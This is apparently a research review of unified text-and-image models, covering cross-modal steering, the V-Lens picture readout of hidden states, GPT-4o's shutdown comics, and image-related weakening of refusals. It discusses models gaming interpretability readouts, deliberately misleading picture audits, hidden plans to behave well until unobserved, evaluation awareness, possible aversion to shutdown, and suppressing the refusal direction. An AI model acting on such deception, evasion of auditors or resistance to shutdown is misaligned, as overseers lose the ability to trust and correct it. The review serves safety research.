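The researchers tried several types of text prompt and several types of picture. The type made little difference, but in most models text and images scored very differently at the input:

| Model | Text prompts | Image prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 1.1 to 1.2 | 9.1 to 9.2 |
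| BAGEL | 5.8 to 6.5 | 9.6 to 10.1 |
| Janus-Pro (7 billion) | 5.3 to 6.8 | 8.3 to 9.8 |
| OmniGen2 | 3.7 to 4.0 | 5.9 to 8.0 |
| Harmon | 4.1 to 4.4 | 3.7 to 5.7 |

The entropy gap in Show-o, about 1.2 for text against 9.2 for images, can't show that the model has separate mechanisms for the two. The measure depends on the number of vectors, and a picture usually supplies more than a sentence. With logarithms to base 2, 20 vectors can't score above 4.3, while 576 can reach 9.17. Longer text prompts did have higher entropy. The measure also depends on the vectors' lengths. Two vectors half a σ apart score 0.32. If both become ten times as long while σ stays fixed, they score 1, even though their directions are the same as before.

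Most of Show-o's gap also disappears in the deeper layers, where text levels off at about 8 and images at about 9. OmniGen2 ends with nearly the same entropy for both, even though another network does the drawing, so similar scores don't indicate shared mechanisms either. Entropy doesn't measure what the vectors represent. A model could use a single "dog" direction in text and pictures and still have more varied vectors for pictures, because these also have to represent fur and lighting.

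Yang and colleagues then measured how much variety a response adds to its prompt by subtracting the entropy of the prompt from that of the prompt and response together. Text responses added more variety than pictures in every model they could compare this way except Harmon. They think Harmon behaves differently because it draws by filling in hidden patches, which resembles predicting missing words, and they suggest that real unification may require such a shared task. But Harmon differs from the other models in many ways, so this one exception only weakly supports that explanation.

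Direct comparisons of hidden states give better evidence of separation. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) studied Chameleon and Emu3, two models trained from scratch on text and images. In Chameleon, text and image states stayed nearly perpendicular at every hidden layer, with a median cosine similarity below 0.10. When the researchers grouped similar states in either model, every group contained only text or only images. Information about a picture reached the text mainly through one token, the marker at the end of the image. Blocking the text's attention to that marker harmed captions more than blocking its attention to all the image tokens.

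Models built on an already trained language model, such as LLaVA, passed the information through many image tokens, and their text and image states mixed in the later layers. So training one network on both text and images from the start kept the two kinds of states more separate.

### Steering pictures with vectors from text

Text and image states can be far apart and still change in the same direction when a concept changes. Zeng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on three autoregressive models that generate both text and images with the same weights: UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5, and Liquid (7 billion parameters).

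For each of eight concepts, the researchers made 100 pairs of sentences and 100 pairs of pictures. The sentences in each pair differed only at the end, as in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". For the pictures, an editing model made, for example, a happy and a sad version of the same portrait, changing nothing else. The steering vector at each layer was, as usual, the average difference between the two sets of hidden states. For a sentence, the researchers used the hidden state of the last token, and for a picture, the average over all image tokens. They scaled each vector to length one and added it, at several strengths, to the tokens the model was generating. They could add a vector from sentences to a picture, or one from pictures to text, without adapting it.

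Gemini 3.7 Flash then compared each steered output with an unsteered one, without knowing which was which, and judged which showed more of the concept. The researchers combined the results for all strengths into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the intended change was visible every time. To measure transfer, they divided two such scores:

recovery = score of a vector from the other modality / score of a vector from the same modality

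In one test on text, averaged over six concepts, vectors from pictures scored 0.47 and vectors from sentences scored 0.56. The picture vectors therefore had 84% of the effect of the sentence vectors.

In the main test on UniAR's middle layers, vectors from text recovered 84% on average when used to steer pictures, and vectors from pictures recovered 74% when used to steer text.

| Concept | Text vector on pictures | Picture vector on text |
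|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 105% | 99% |
| Old or young | 129% | 74% |
| Dirty or clean | 94% | 92% |
| Chaotic or peaceful | 77% | 90% |
| Large or small | 73% | 18% |
| Near or far | 85% | 96% |
| Right or left | 7% | not measurable |
| Red or blue | 100% | 47% |
| **Average** | **84%** | **74%** |

The average for pictures includes the failure on left and right, while the average for text leaves that concept out because even vectors from text barely steered text on it. Without left and right, the average for pictures is about 95%, so transfer from text to pictures was clearly stronger than transfer from pictures to text.

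The failure on left and right isn't surprising, because the researchers added the same vector to every image token, which is a poor way to make one side of a picture differ from the other. Image generators also tend to have trouble with spatial relations. The failure suggests that Gemini, the judge, didn't simply report the intended change whenever steering disturbed a picture.

Emu3.5 and Liquid have even higher average recoveries on pictures, 110% and 120% across layers, but these are inflated because recovery is divided by the score of the vector from pictures, which was low in both models. In the middle layers, those vectors scored only 0.44 and 0.43 on pictures, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. A vector from text that scored 0.50 on pictures would therefore have a recovery of 114% in Emu3.5 but only 60% in UniAR. Vectors from text were also tested over a wider range of strengths. On Emu3.5's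 pictures, their maximum was 5, compared with 1.5 for vectors from pictures, because each range ended just past the point where outputs broke down. A high recovery therefore doesn't mean that the two vectors work equally well at the same strength.

Some concepts that seem to belong to one modality also affected the other. In UniAR, the researchers made a vector from pairs of formal and informal sentences, such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". When they used it to steer image generation towards formality, the model drew suits, dress shoes and neatly stacked laundry, though none of the prompts mentioned clothing style. They made another vector from sharp and pixelated versions of the same pictures. When steered towards low resolution, the model wrote shorter descriptions with words such as "blurry", and in one case added that it wasn't sure what it was doing. That answer had 36 words, compared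 with 65 without steering. Other vectors of the same size, including random ones, gave answers of 57 to 73 words.

These transfers happened even though UniAR, like Chameleon, keeps its representations of text and images apart. The average happy picture was 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad picture. To see how this is possible, suppose sad text lies at (0, 0), happy text at (1, 0), sad pictures at (0, 50) and happy pictures at (1, 50). Text and pictures are far apart, but the step from sad to happy is (1, 0) in both.

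In UniAR, the real steps had a cosine similarity of 0.47 for happiness and 0.60 for colour, far above the ±0.03 expected by chance. For happiness, the similarity was only 0.09 in Emu3.5 and 0.02 in Liquid, but vectors from text also made these models' pictures happier. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can evidently have the same visible effect, so successful transfer is weaker evidence of a single shared direction in these two models than in UniAR.

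Zeng and colleagues speculate that UniAR does better because its image codes come from a vision encoder aligned with language, while the other two models use codes trained to reconstruct pixels. All three models use shared weights, so weight sharing may not explain UniAR's advantage. If the image codes do explain it, some of the shared structure was already present in the codes that UniAR learned to predict.

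Zeng and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wang and Li, who worked mainly on BAGEL and found that vectors transferred from text to pictures but barely from pictures to text. BAGEL's separate weights could explain this, but Wang and Li also built their vectors differently and tested short answers instead of free text.

### Edited facts that don't reach the picture

Zeng and colleagues' evidence against unification includes a study of edited facts. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed a few middle layers of a language model so that it would, for example, describe apples as blue. They then asked for a picture of an apple without mentioning the colour. They did this for 2,971 subjects in three models, OmniGen2, BLIP3o-4B and Ovis-U1, and had a vision-language model check the pictures.

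For facts about relations, such as a person's occupation, edits changed the text in up to 92% of cases. But the best overall result for pictures was 18.5%, from BLIP3o-4B with an editing method called PMET. The fairest comparison is with the same model and method in text, where edits succeeded 76% of the time.

Some of the failure was already present in text. The text test only checked whether the model completed a particular statement with the right first token. For attributes such as colour, success in text fell by about 70% when the prompt placed the object in a realistic scene. Such an edit changes the model's response to one wording more than its general concept of an apple.

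The researchers then had each edited model write down the relevant fact before drawing, and gave the result to the image generator along with the prompt. This raised the share of correct pictures from 9.7% to 28.3% in Ovis-U1, but only from 18.5% to 19.3% in BLIP3o-4B. In Ovis-U1, editing had barely moved the average vector that reached the image generator without the written step, by a cosine distance of 0.018, compared with 0.154 when the step was added.

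All three models draw with a separate diffusion transformer, so the experiment measures how well an edit to one network carries over to another. It provides little evidence about models such as UniAR, where the edited weights would also draw the image.

### When drawing and understanding help each other

Sharing weights also affects what a model learns. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (September 2026) trained several versions of one small model, starting from a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. They used neither a pretrained vision encoder nor a separate image compressor, so nearly everything the model learned about images came from the training they controlled.

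The first design used the same weights for text, images the model was interpreting and images it was drawing. The second sent all image tokens through a separate branch, joined to the text by attention. The third used a separate branch only for images the model was drawing. For the first two designs, the researchers compared joint training with training separate models for understanding and drawing.

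| Design | Training | Documents and charts | Match with prompt (GenEval2) | Picture quality (HPSv3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | separate | 72.0 | 51.2 | 7.1 |
| Everything shared | joint | 72.1 | 51.0 | 5.9 |
| Own branch for all images | separate | 66.8 | 57.6 | 7.7 |
| Own branch for all images | joint | 62.1 | 63.5 | 8.0 |
| Own branch for drawing only | joint | 72.1 | 64.0 | 7.9 |

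When everything was shared, joint training slightly improved understanding but made the pictures worse. When all images had their own branch, it improved the pictures but made understanding worse. The third design avoided both losses. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the third model was also trained to reconstruct partly hidden pictures, and the results don't include separately trained versions of it.

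*Architecture Decoupling Is Not All You Need For Unified Multimodal Model* (2025) reports that separating the weights pushes a model towards different attention patterns for understanding and drawing, like those of specialised models, which may explain why separation helps. In *Understanding and Harnessing Sparsity in Unified Multimodal Models*, He, Deng and colleagues (2025) removed parts of unified models and found that drawing survived large cuts to the parts for understanding, but even moderate cuts to the parts for drawing visibly damaged the pictures.

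Joint training helped most when both tasks needed the same knowledge. Wu and colleagues taught their third model to solve geometry problems, and its score on one test rose from 59.9% to 65.4% when it also learned to draw and edit geometric diagrams. Learning to describe the same diagrams in words raised the score only to 63.6%, so the gain didn't come from the extra data alone. On a second geometry test, though, describing helped slightly more than drawing.

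A similar test used vector graphics, which are pictures written as code. One task was to write the code for a picture, and the other was to draw the picture from its code. Training on both tasks raised the score for writing code from 80.6 to 81.7 and the score for drawing from 80.2 to 86.5. The jointly trained model was also better at answering questions about how a picture would look from its code alone. This suggests that the model had learned something about how code relates to appearance that it could use both to write code and to draw.

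*Transferability Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (Kang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) also investigates whether training a capability in one task improves it in the other. Wu and colleagues cite it as evidence that understanding and generation can help each other, though mainly on carefully designed tasks.

### How the results fit together

These results conflict less than they appear to. UniAR shows that a model can have shared directions despite nearly perpendicular hidden states and different entropies. A steering vector pushes a general concept into every generated token, whereas an edited fact affects the output only if the prompt triggers it at the right moment. A model could therefore have one direction for "blue" and still draw a red apple because the drawing prompt never triggered the edited fact.

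The depth at which text and images meet in the model may matter too. In *Uni-X*, Hao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that text and images push shared weights in conflicting directions during training, mostly in the shallow and deep layers and less in the middle, where hidden states are more abstract. In all three models that Zeng and colleagues steered, vectors from text worked best on pictures in the middle layers, though often by a small margin. Vectors from pictures worked best on text in early or late layers, which fits this pattern less well. In *LatentUMM*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute inconsistent behaviour to mismatched routes into and out of a shared space, not to a lack of shared representations.

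Fully shared models most likely use some of the same concepts for writing and drawing, including mood, cleanliness and probably age, but not all. The evidence is good for UniAR, weaker for Emu3.5 and Liquid, and mostly missing for designs with separate weights. Two experiments would help separate the effect of the design from that of the method. One is to edit facts in UniAR and check its pictures, and the other is to repeat the steering tests on BAGEL and OmniGen2 with the same recipe.

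### Image generators as a separate class

The case for giving this research low priority is based on the view that image generators are a separate, harmless class of network with nothing to plan for. That description still fits diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, but not Emu3.5, which uses the same weights to draw and to write text. Even a system with separate networks may reason before it draws, as ChatGPT does in its thinking mode.

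This doesn't make drawing dangerous in itself. None of these experiments looked for a goal, and a shared direction for happiness isn't evidence of one. Someone who favours studying language models can welcome the steering results, because they suggest that methods developed on text will sometimes control pictures without extra work. Zeng and colleagues hope that interventions that make a model's text safer will also carry over to images, but they tested only concepts such as mood, size and colour. They also suggest that researchers could build a vector in whichever modality is easier, so work on images could help control text.

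The edited facts are a reason not to assume such transfer will happen. Gao and colleagues warn that someone could exploit the gap to build a model that writes one thing and draws another. A developer who corrects a false belief and checks only the model's written answers could leave the same error in its pictures. Safety training might have a similar gap, and shared weights alone don't rule that out.

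## What a model's pictures reveal about its reasoning and preferences

A unified model's image generator makes pictures from hidden states that the model also uses to process text, so researchers can take a hidden state from another task, such as a half-answered question, and have the generator turn it into a picture. People outside the laboratories can more crudely ask a chatbot for a picture of itself. If either kind of picture were good evidence about the language model, image generators would matter to alignment researchers even if every picture they made for customers were harmless.

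### Drawing a hidden state

To answer "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", a model has to work out that the animal is an elephant and then that elephants live in Africa. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, asked four unified models this question, and all four answered "Africa" without writing the word "elephant". When the researchers had each model draw its hidden state at the word "animal", the pictures showed elephants.

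In the V-Lens method, the model receives a short drawing request, usually "a photo of a thing". At a chosen layer R, the researchers replace the hidden state of "thing" with the one from "animal", and the model then draws as usual. The method doesn't require training a decoder.

The hidden state may come from a different layer, ℓ, where typical values differ from those at layer R, so the researchers convert it first. If h is the hidden state and μ_ℓ is the average hidden state at layer ℓ, they compute

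x = h − μ_ℓ

v = μ_R + s_R · Dx / ‖Dx‖

and insert v. D multiplies each coordinate by σ_R/σ_ℓ, the ratio of that coordinate's spread at the two layers, and s_R is the typical distance of a hidden state from the average at layer R. All these quantities come from ordinary passages of text that have nothing to do with the test questions.

Suppose a hidden state at layer ℓ has only two coordinates and differs from that layer's average by (2, 3). If the spreads are (1, 3) at layer ℓ and (2, 2) at layer R, rescaling turns the difference into (4, 2), which has a length of about 4.5. If hidden states at layer R typically lie 10 away from their average, the method stretches the vector to (8.9, 4.5) and adds that average. The averages matter most. Without either one, the method almost never worked on BAGEL or SenseNova-U1, while dropping the ratio of spreads made little difference.

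To choose R, the researchers inserted the hidden states of 12 plain nouns, such as "piano", and took the latest layer at which the model still drew all 12 recognisably. R was layer 8 of 28 in BAGEL and layer 27 of 28 in Show-o2.

Three vision-language models judged the pictures. A hidden state counted as a success if at least two judges recognised the right object as the main subject in at least two of three drawings. The judges were right on 146 of 156 pictures with known contents.

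### How often the pictures are right

Braun and colleagues wrote 16 questions like the one about the elephant and kept those that each model answered correctly without naming the object in between. They compared the pictures with three text readouts of the same hidden states: the logit lens, a version of it with a learned correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens. A text readout succeeded if the object's name was among its ten most likely words.

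| Model | Picture, last word of description | Best text readout there | Picture, best later word | Best text readout there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 10 of 15 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Show-o2 | 10 of 15 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 10 of 14 | 4 | 13 | 14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 8 of 12 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

At the end of the description, the object appeared in the pictures for at least two thirds of the questions, and in the text readouts for at most four questions per model. Liquid's pictures showed it for 11 of 13 questions.

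The two-thirds figure fell to about a third on new questions. The researchers wrote 72 of these for three of the models to compare different versions of the method. The pictures showed the object in 10 of 35 questions for BAGEL, 15 of 30 for Show-o2 and 8 of 39 for SenseNova-U1, even though a question counted as a success if any of several layers worked. The judges had more wrong answers to choose from, which may explain part of the drop. Still, a third is the safer estimate. The hidden state clearly contributes something, because putting the word itself in the drawing request, as in "a photo of an animal", produced the right object in only 3 of the 104 cases.

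The comparison with text also favours the pictures less than it appears to. At later words, the text readouts did as well as the pictures or better in three of the four models. The tests also differed, since a picture had to match one of a few options, while a name had to rank in the top ten of an entire vocabulary. And the logit lens favours whichever word is likely to come next, which is "live" after "the biggest land animal". Comparing the V-Lens with Krojer and colleagues' LatentLens would be fairer.

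A stricter test used 30 pairs of questions whose descriptions ended with the same word. In one pair, one question described a huge land animal with a long trunk and tusks, and the other described a whiskered Arctic animal with flippers and long tusks. The method had to draw an elephant from the first "tusks" and a walrus from the second. It got both right in 2 pairs for BAGEL, 4 for SenseNova-U1, 6 for HunyuanImage-3.0 and 8 for Show-o2. The scores for BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 aren't significantly better than chance.

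The pictures were much better at separating two meanings of one word. When a sentence mentioned a furry bat asleep in an attic and a wooden bat among baseball equipment, the method had to draw the animal from one "bat" and the baseball bat from the other. It succeeded for 12.5 of 20 words in BAGEL and 15 of 20 in each of the other three models (a half means it worked with the two meanings in only one order). But here the text names the object, so the model only has to choose a meaning.

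Pictures can also show when a concept fades. Just before Show-o2 gave its answer, pictures made from its hidden state showed the unnamed object in 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and in none at layer 27. The lens could still draw the object at both layers when an ordinary sentence named it, so the lens hadn't stopped working. By the last layer, the hidden state presumably represented the answer instead.

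None of this proves that the model used the elephant to get the answer "Africa". To test that, researchers could copy the hidden state from a kangaroo question into the elephant question and see whether the answer changes to "Australia".

In the experiment closest to a search for a concealed thought, the models were told to copy a sentence word for word while thinking about something else. When Show-o2 was told to think about a bicycle, all three drawings produced from the word "the" in its copy showed a bicycle, and none did without that instruction. This worked at almost no other word, and HunyuanImage-3.0 copied the sentence faithfully enough to count in only 46 of 112 attempts. The prompt also named the bicycle, whereas a researcher looking for a hidden goal wouldn't have put the goal in the prompt.

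### Training the model through its pictures

The V-Lens can fail even when the model interprets a text correctly. After "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it", the hidden state of "it" should produce a picture of a sandwich. If the second sentence is "He lit it" instead, it should produce a candle. The V-Lens got both pictures right for 16 of 20 such pairs in Show-o2, but for none in BAGEL or HunyuanImage-3.0.

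Braun and colleagues therefore trained the hidden states to draw correctly, which they call lens tuning. They add a few trainable weights to the layers before R and leave the generator frozen. The target z is a picture that the model itself drew when asked for a sandwich. They mix it with noise ε along the straight path that FLUX uses, which gives zₜ, and minimise

L = average of ‖f(zₜ, t, request containing h) − (ε − z)‖²

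This is an ordinary training loss for an image generator, except that it is used to adjust the hidden state h of "it" instead of the generator. Across three sets of new texts, the share of pairs with two correct pictures rose from 2% to 86% in BAGEL, from 11% to 94% in SenseNova-U1 and from 6% to 86% in HunyuanImage-3.0. The new texts included nouns, verbs and sentence forms left out of training, and verbs were the hardest.

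Training on a readout may make it less trustworthy. Dubach raises this worry about a text readout in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*. If developers reward a model for harmless-looking readouts, the model may learn to satisfy whoever reads them. Braun and colleagues' own comparisons, mostly in their supplement, give this worry a good deal of support. They also tried several other kinds of training and asked the models in words what "it" referred to after each one.

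| Training | BAGEL, pictures | BAGEL, words | SenseNova-U1, pictures | SenseNova-U1, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 78% | 11% | 83% |
| Naming the object in text | 2% | 97% | 16% | 97% |
| Lens tuning | 86% | 74% | 94% | 92% |
| Making "it" resemble the object's word | 68% | 54% | 85% | 5% |
| Lens tuning on pictures of a wrong object | 0% | 49% | 0% | 61% |

The picture columns count pairs and the word columns count single texts, so only changes within a column are comparable. In BAGEL, lens tuning greatly improved the pictures but not the written answers, and training on text did the reverse. With one method, SenseNova-U1 produced correct pictures for 85% of pairs but could name the object only 5% of the time. It is evidently easy to change what the pronoun's picture shows without changing what the model can say about the pronoun, and vice versa.

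Another experiment shows that someone could deliberately make a model's pictures misleading. The models read short stories, such as one in which a slice of white bread spends three minutes in a toaster, and then had to say whether the bread was now white or brown. The researchers tuned Show-o2 to draw the wrong outcome, which it then did in 49 to 56 of 80 stories, up from 33. The number of correct written answers hardly changed, going from 29 to 27 or 28. An auditor relying on the pictures would have concluded that the model had become worse at following the stories.

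Lens tuning might still be a useful way to teach models. Tuning Show-o2 towards the right outcomes raised its correct answers from 36% to 50%. Copying the tuned model's hidden states for the story's subject into the original model raised the original's score on a second set of stories from 41 to between 47 and 49 out of 56, so part of the improvement came from those hidden states. But these gains were on stories used in training. And in HunyuanImage-3.0, pictures of the wrong outcome helped nearly as much as pictures of the right one, which suggests that most of its gain had little to do with what the pictures showed.

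A developer who wants to train a model through pictures should therefore audit it with a different readout and keep a copy from before the training for comparison. These checks may still not be enough if both readouts depend on the same directions.

### Whether a plan has a picture

A plan to behave well until the developers stop watching is harder to draw than an elephant or toast. The V-Lens would still produce some picture from the hidden state behind such a plan, perhaps a masked man or an empty office, and the researcher would have to guess what it meant. Braun and colleagues tested objects, colours and visible conditions, and say they haven't established reliable readings of numbers, relations or abstract ideas. Each picture also takes 9 to 110 seconds to draw, which is slow for checking every word of a long conversation.

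Text is a more natural medium than pictures for describing plans. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to put a hidden state into words and another to rebuild the hidden state from that description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the example of a couplet for which Claude Opus 4.6 had planned the rhyme "rabbit" before reaching the end of the line. A picture could have shown the rabbit, but it could hardly have shown that the model planned to use it as a rhyme. Dubach reports that, on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, the same method found signs that a model recognised an evaluation. It is hard to imagine a drawing that would distinguish "this is an evaluation" from "this is a coding problem". Written descriptions can, however, contain false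 claims.

A good way to check a description of a hidden state is to rebuild the state from it. Furuichi and Tan (2026) tried this with pictures in *Pixel Auto-Encoder*. They trained one network to turn each hidden state in the middle of a small language model into a 32 × 32 pixel picture, and another to turn the picture back into a hidden state. The rest of the model then ran on the rebuilt state, so it received only the information the picture had kept. They also trained the first network to make its pictures resemble symbols for 1,613 concepts, such as a ram or a glass of milk.

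The symbols had some influence on the model's predictions. After "My favorite animal is the", its most likely next word was "elephant". When the researchers replaced the picture at "the" with the symbol for a bird, the most likely word became "bird", and with the symbol for milk it became "milk". Over 72 such replacements, the new concept's word was among the ten most likely next words 37 times and ranked first 14 times.

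But a person couldn't see most of what the model needed from the pictures. Furuichi and Tan took the positions where the pictures most resembled their symbols and changed 1% of the pixels, about ten, to random colours. The picture's similarity to the symbol fell only from 0.90 to 0.88, but the model's perplexity doubled from 41 to 84. With 5% of the pixels changed, perplexity rose to 727, while the similarity was still 0.81. So two pictures of a ram that look the same to a person can lead the model to very different predictions. The V-Lens doesn't pass its pictures back to the model, so nobody knows how much of a hidden state they leave out. They probably leave out a lot, since one drawing of an elephant can't contain everything the model has computed about the question.

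### GPT-4o's comics about itself

In April 2025, Daniel Tan and a LessWrong user called eggsyntax posted a note on how GPT-4o responds to the prospect of being shut down. Sadness appeared in 2 of 12 text answers and 11 of 12 comics. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments, so it needs an explanation even though the samples are small.

The most worrying explanation is that GPT-4o has some aversion to shutdown, and that OpenAI trained it not to express this in writing but did not give its image generation the same training. Weaker training on pictures could also produce the gap without any aversion, because the model may repeat what fiction says about robots when it draws. Or the comic format may be the cause, since a comic about a machine facing shutdown would be poor if the machine showed no feeling.

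A commenter on the note asked GPT-4o for a short plain-text note instead of a comic and got answers similar to those in the comics. When an image contained a long text, the text sounded like the usual assistant. If both observations hold up, the difference comes from whether the answer is short and expressive or long and explanatory, and pictures reveal no more about the model's preferences than similar text does. But these checks were informal. A proper test would compare short and long answers in both text and images, using far more than 12 of each.

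*AI self portraits aren't accurate*, a LessWrong essay from later that month, argued that the bleak pictures result from the prompt. ChatGPT's instructions consist largely of rules and restrictions, and the model predicts what a character bound by such rules would draw about its life. Some details can't be true. In one comic, ChatGPT was tired of "another jailbreak attempt", although it then had no memory of other users' conversations. When told to bear in mind how good it is not to feel pain, ChatGPT immediately drew different comics.

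The essay also argued that if a language model can be sad at all, its sadness probably consists of features that are active when it deals with sad things. A depressed person remains depressed while choosing groceries, so a portrait of ChatGPT as depressed would be accurate only if those features were active even while it proofreads an email. According to the essay, this is very unlikely, since ChatGPT answers most questions cheerfully.

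Commenters objected that a model's cheerfulness proves little when its developer requires it, and that someone would have to look at the model's features. One pointed to an earlier study in which Anthropic asked Claude about itself and found that a leading feature was for saying "I'm fine" without meaning it. The essay's author replied that this study also relied on a model answering questions about itself, and that a feature for pretending to be fine would be convincing only if it was active during ordinary work. But a feature active nearly all the time would be hard to recognise as one for pretending.

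The commenters were right that pictures alone can't settle this. A good first test on an open model would use Zeng and colleagues' vector for happy and sad, which steers both text and pictures in UniAR. Researchers could measure how active the vector is while the model writes about shutdown, draws a comic about shutdown, and corrects someone's spelling. High activity only during the comic would support the essay. If activity were also high during the spelling correction, the comics would deserve more attention, but that still wouldn't show that the model feels anything.

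A model's preferences can also be checked against its behaviour. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did when they moved through a virtual environment and chose conversation topics under varying costs and rewards. Statements and behaviour correlated reliably, though Tagliabue and Dung were unsure whether they had measured welfare. Nobody seems to have asked whether a model that draws itself weeping at shutdown would give up anything to avoid being shut down.

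No one seems to have repeated the count on a later model. The closest thing is a trend that began on X in January 2026, when people asked ChatGPT to "create an image of how I treat you". Firstpost's *How overworked is your ChatGPT?* (2026) describes pictures of chatbots buried in paperwork or chained to computers. Other users got cosy scenes with a friendly robot. By then ChatGPT could draw on past conversations, and people shared the pictures they found striking, so the trend doesn't show how common the bleak ones were.

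GPT-4o tended to draw itself as a brown-haired white man, but a consistent self-image doesn't necessarily express a preference. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Sees Itself as a Smiling Brown-Haired White Man*, the researcher Daniel Paleka suggested that OpenAI might have chosen a default person to avoid depicting real ones, that the figure might be an inside joke, or that it might have come from the training data. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) found political leanings in both ChatGPT's text and its images, but their strength and direction depended on the theme, so the images didn't differ from the text in one consistent direction.

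A third medium might help separate a model's tendencies from those of its image generator. *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026) studies agents that draw by writing programs, by using a mouse, or by choosing pixels one at a time. The paper reports that separate runs often produce similar compositions, and suggests that all these drawings express one internal representation of the scene. This is still a hypothesis, but if a model's shutdown comics were just as sad when it drew them in code, neglected training on images would be a very unlikely cause of the sadness.

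### What a model can draw but not describe

A model's pictures can reveal that it knows what something looks like even when it can't put that knowledge into words. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-5 draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, separately, describe them. About 6% of the checked details were wrong in the drawings, compared with 45% in the descriptions. For the second Harry Potter film, the description gave Harry a wand instead of his sword. Only the descriptions included whole characters or objects that the model had invented, although the researchers had told it to put accuracy before completeness.

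In ChatGPT, this could happen because two networks have memorized different things. Aerni and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Janus-Pro and Harmon. They trained each model on the names and portraits of 600 invented people, changing only the weights of its language model. Given a name, both models drew the right hair, eyes and accessories, but they did barely better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the same features. The knowledge was in the language model's own weights, but the models could barely use it to answer written questions.

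This is a better reason to examine pictures than anything in the comics, because a poster or a portrait can be compared with an original. Asking a model to draw a private person is a better test of whether it has memorised their face than asking it in writing, since its written answers may wrongly suggest that it hasn't. The V-Lens extends this approach to objects that a model represents while working out an answer, but researchers usually have no original to check those pictures against. So far, pictures have shown nothing about a model's preferences or plans that a differently worded request for text couldn't also show.

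## Whether safety training on text covers the images a model sees and makes

The case for giving image models low priority depends on the assumption that a language model trained to behave well in text will still behave well once developers add images. Developers teach refusals mainly with text, because harmful images are harder to collect and unpleasant to label. The assumption could be wrong for the images the model sees or the images it makes.

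### How adding vision weakens refusals

Training a language model to handle images can weaken its refusals even when a request contains no picture. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, gave 630 harmful written requests to several models built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The original responded safely 98.1% of the time, and the version that also takes images did so 98.7% of the time. Among unified models, which both take and generate images, the figure was 89.4% for Show-o2, 66.0% for Tar-7B and 51.4% for BAGEL.

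The probability of opening a response with a word typical of refusals was 94% for Qwen2.5-7B, 17% for Tar-7B and about 0.002% for BAGEL. BAGEL still responded safely half the time, so the opening word doesn't fully determine whether a response is safe.

Images may not be the cause of this loss, since fine-tuning on text alone can also undo safety training. Peng and colleagues compared finished models that differ in many ways. The version that only takes images did well, which suggests that developers can add vision without this loss.

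A model can also keep refusing harmful text but fail to refuse when the harm is in a picture. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) tested five vision-language models with harmful pictures. The models refused between 76.6% and 96.5% of the time when the written request was also openly harmful, but between 16.7% and 65.3% of the time when the wording was neutral and only the picture revealed the harm.

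### What the refusal direction shows

In 2024 Arditi, Nanda and others found that a single direction in a language model's hidden states largely governs whether it refuses. If researchers suppress that direction, the model complies with harmful requests. D'Incà and colleagues wanted to strengthen it instead, and to do so for pictures without using any harmful pictures. They ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless written instructions through each model and built a steering vector d in the usual way, subtracting the average hidden state for accepted requests from the average for refused ones and scaling the result to length one. The simplest way to strengthen refusal is

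h ← h + α(h · d)d

This edit pushes a hidden state further in whichever direction it already leans. The researchers tried it while three of the models captioned harmful and harmless pictures. In most layers, the models refused harmful pictures more often than harmless ones, so a direction found in text carries over to pictures. But in layer 10 of Gemma 3, the edit made the model refuse 96.4% of the harmless pictures.

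This happened because the refusal direction barely separated harmful pictures from harmless ones in the hidden states of Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. In Gemma 3, both kinds lay far along the direction because the presence of any picture moved the hidden state, which hid the smaller difference made by the picture's content.

This only partly explains why vision weakens refusals. If position along the direction alone determined refusal, an unedited Gemma 3 would refuse harmless photographs, but it refused only 0.1% of them. The finding matters more for monitoring, because an alarm threshold set on text could produce constant false alarms when applied to an agent that reads screenshots.

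### MARS

D'Incà and colleagues' method, called MARS, corrects for the shift. It works at one layer, while the model produces the first token of its response:

1. Subtract m, the average hidden state for 128 pictures filled with random colours, which gives c = h − m.
2. Compute c · d. If the result is zero or negative, leave the hidden state alone.
3. If it is positive, replace h with h + r·d, where r is the distance from c to the nearer of the two text averages.

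Suppose a harmless photograph scores 8 along the refusal direction, a harmful one scores 10, and the coloured pictures average 9. Subtracting that average gives scores of −1 and 1, so MARS changes only the harmful one. The size of the change depends only on r, not directly on how far the score is above zero.

The researchers also used text to choose the layer. They looked for one where a new set of instructions gave a similar direction and where harmful and harmless instructions were easy to tell apart. The chosen layer ranged from 22 to 26, depending on the model.

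| Model | Harmful pictures refused | Harmless pictures refused | MMMU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 26.5% → 26.6% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 34.8% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 36.5% → 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 39.3% → 39.3% |
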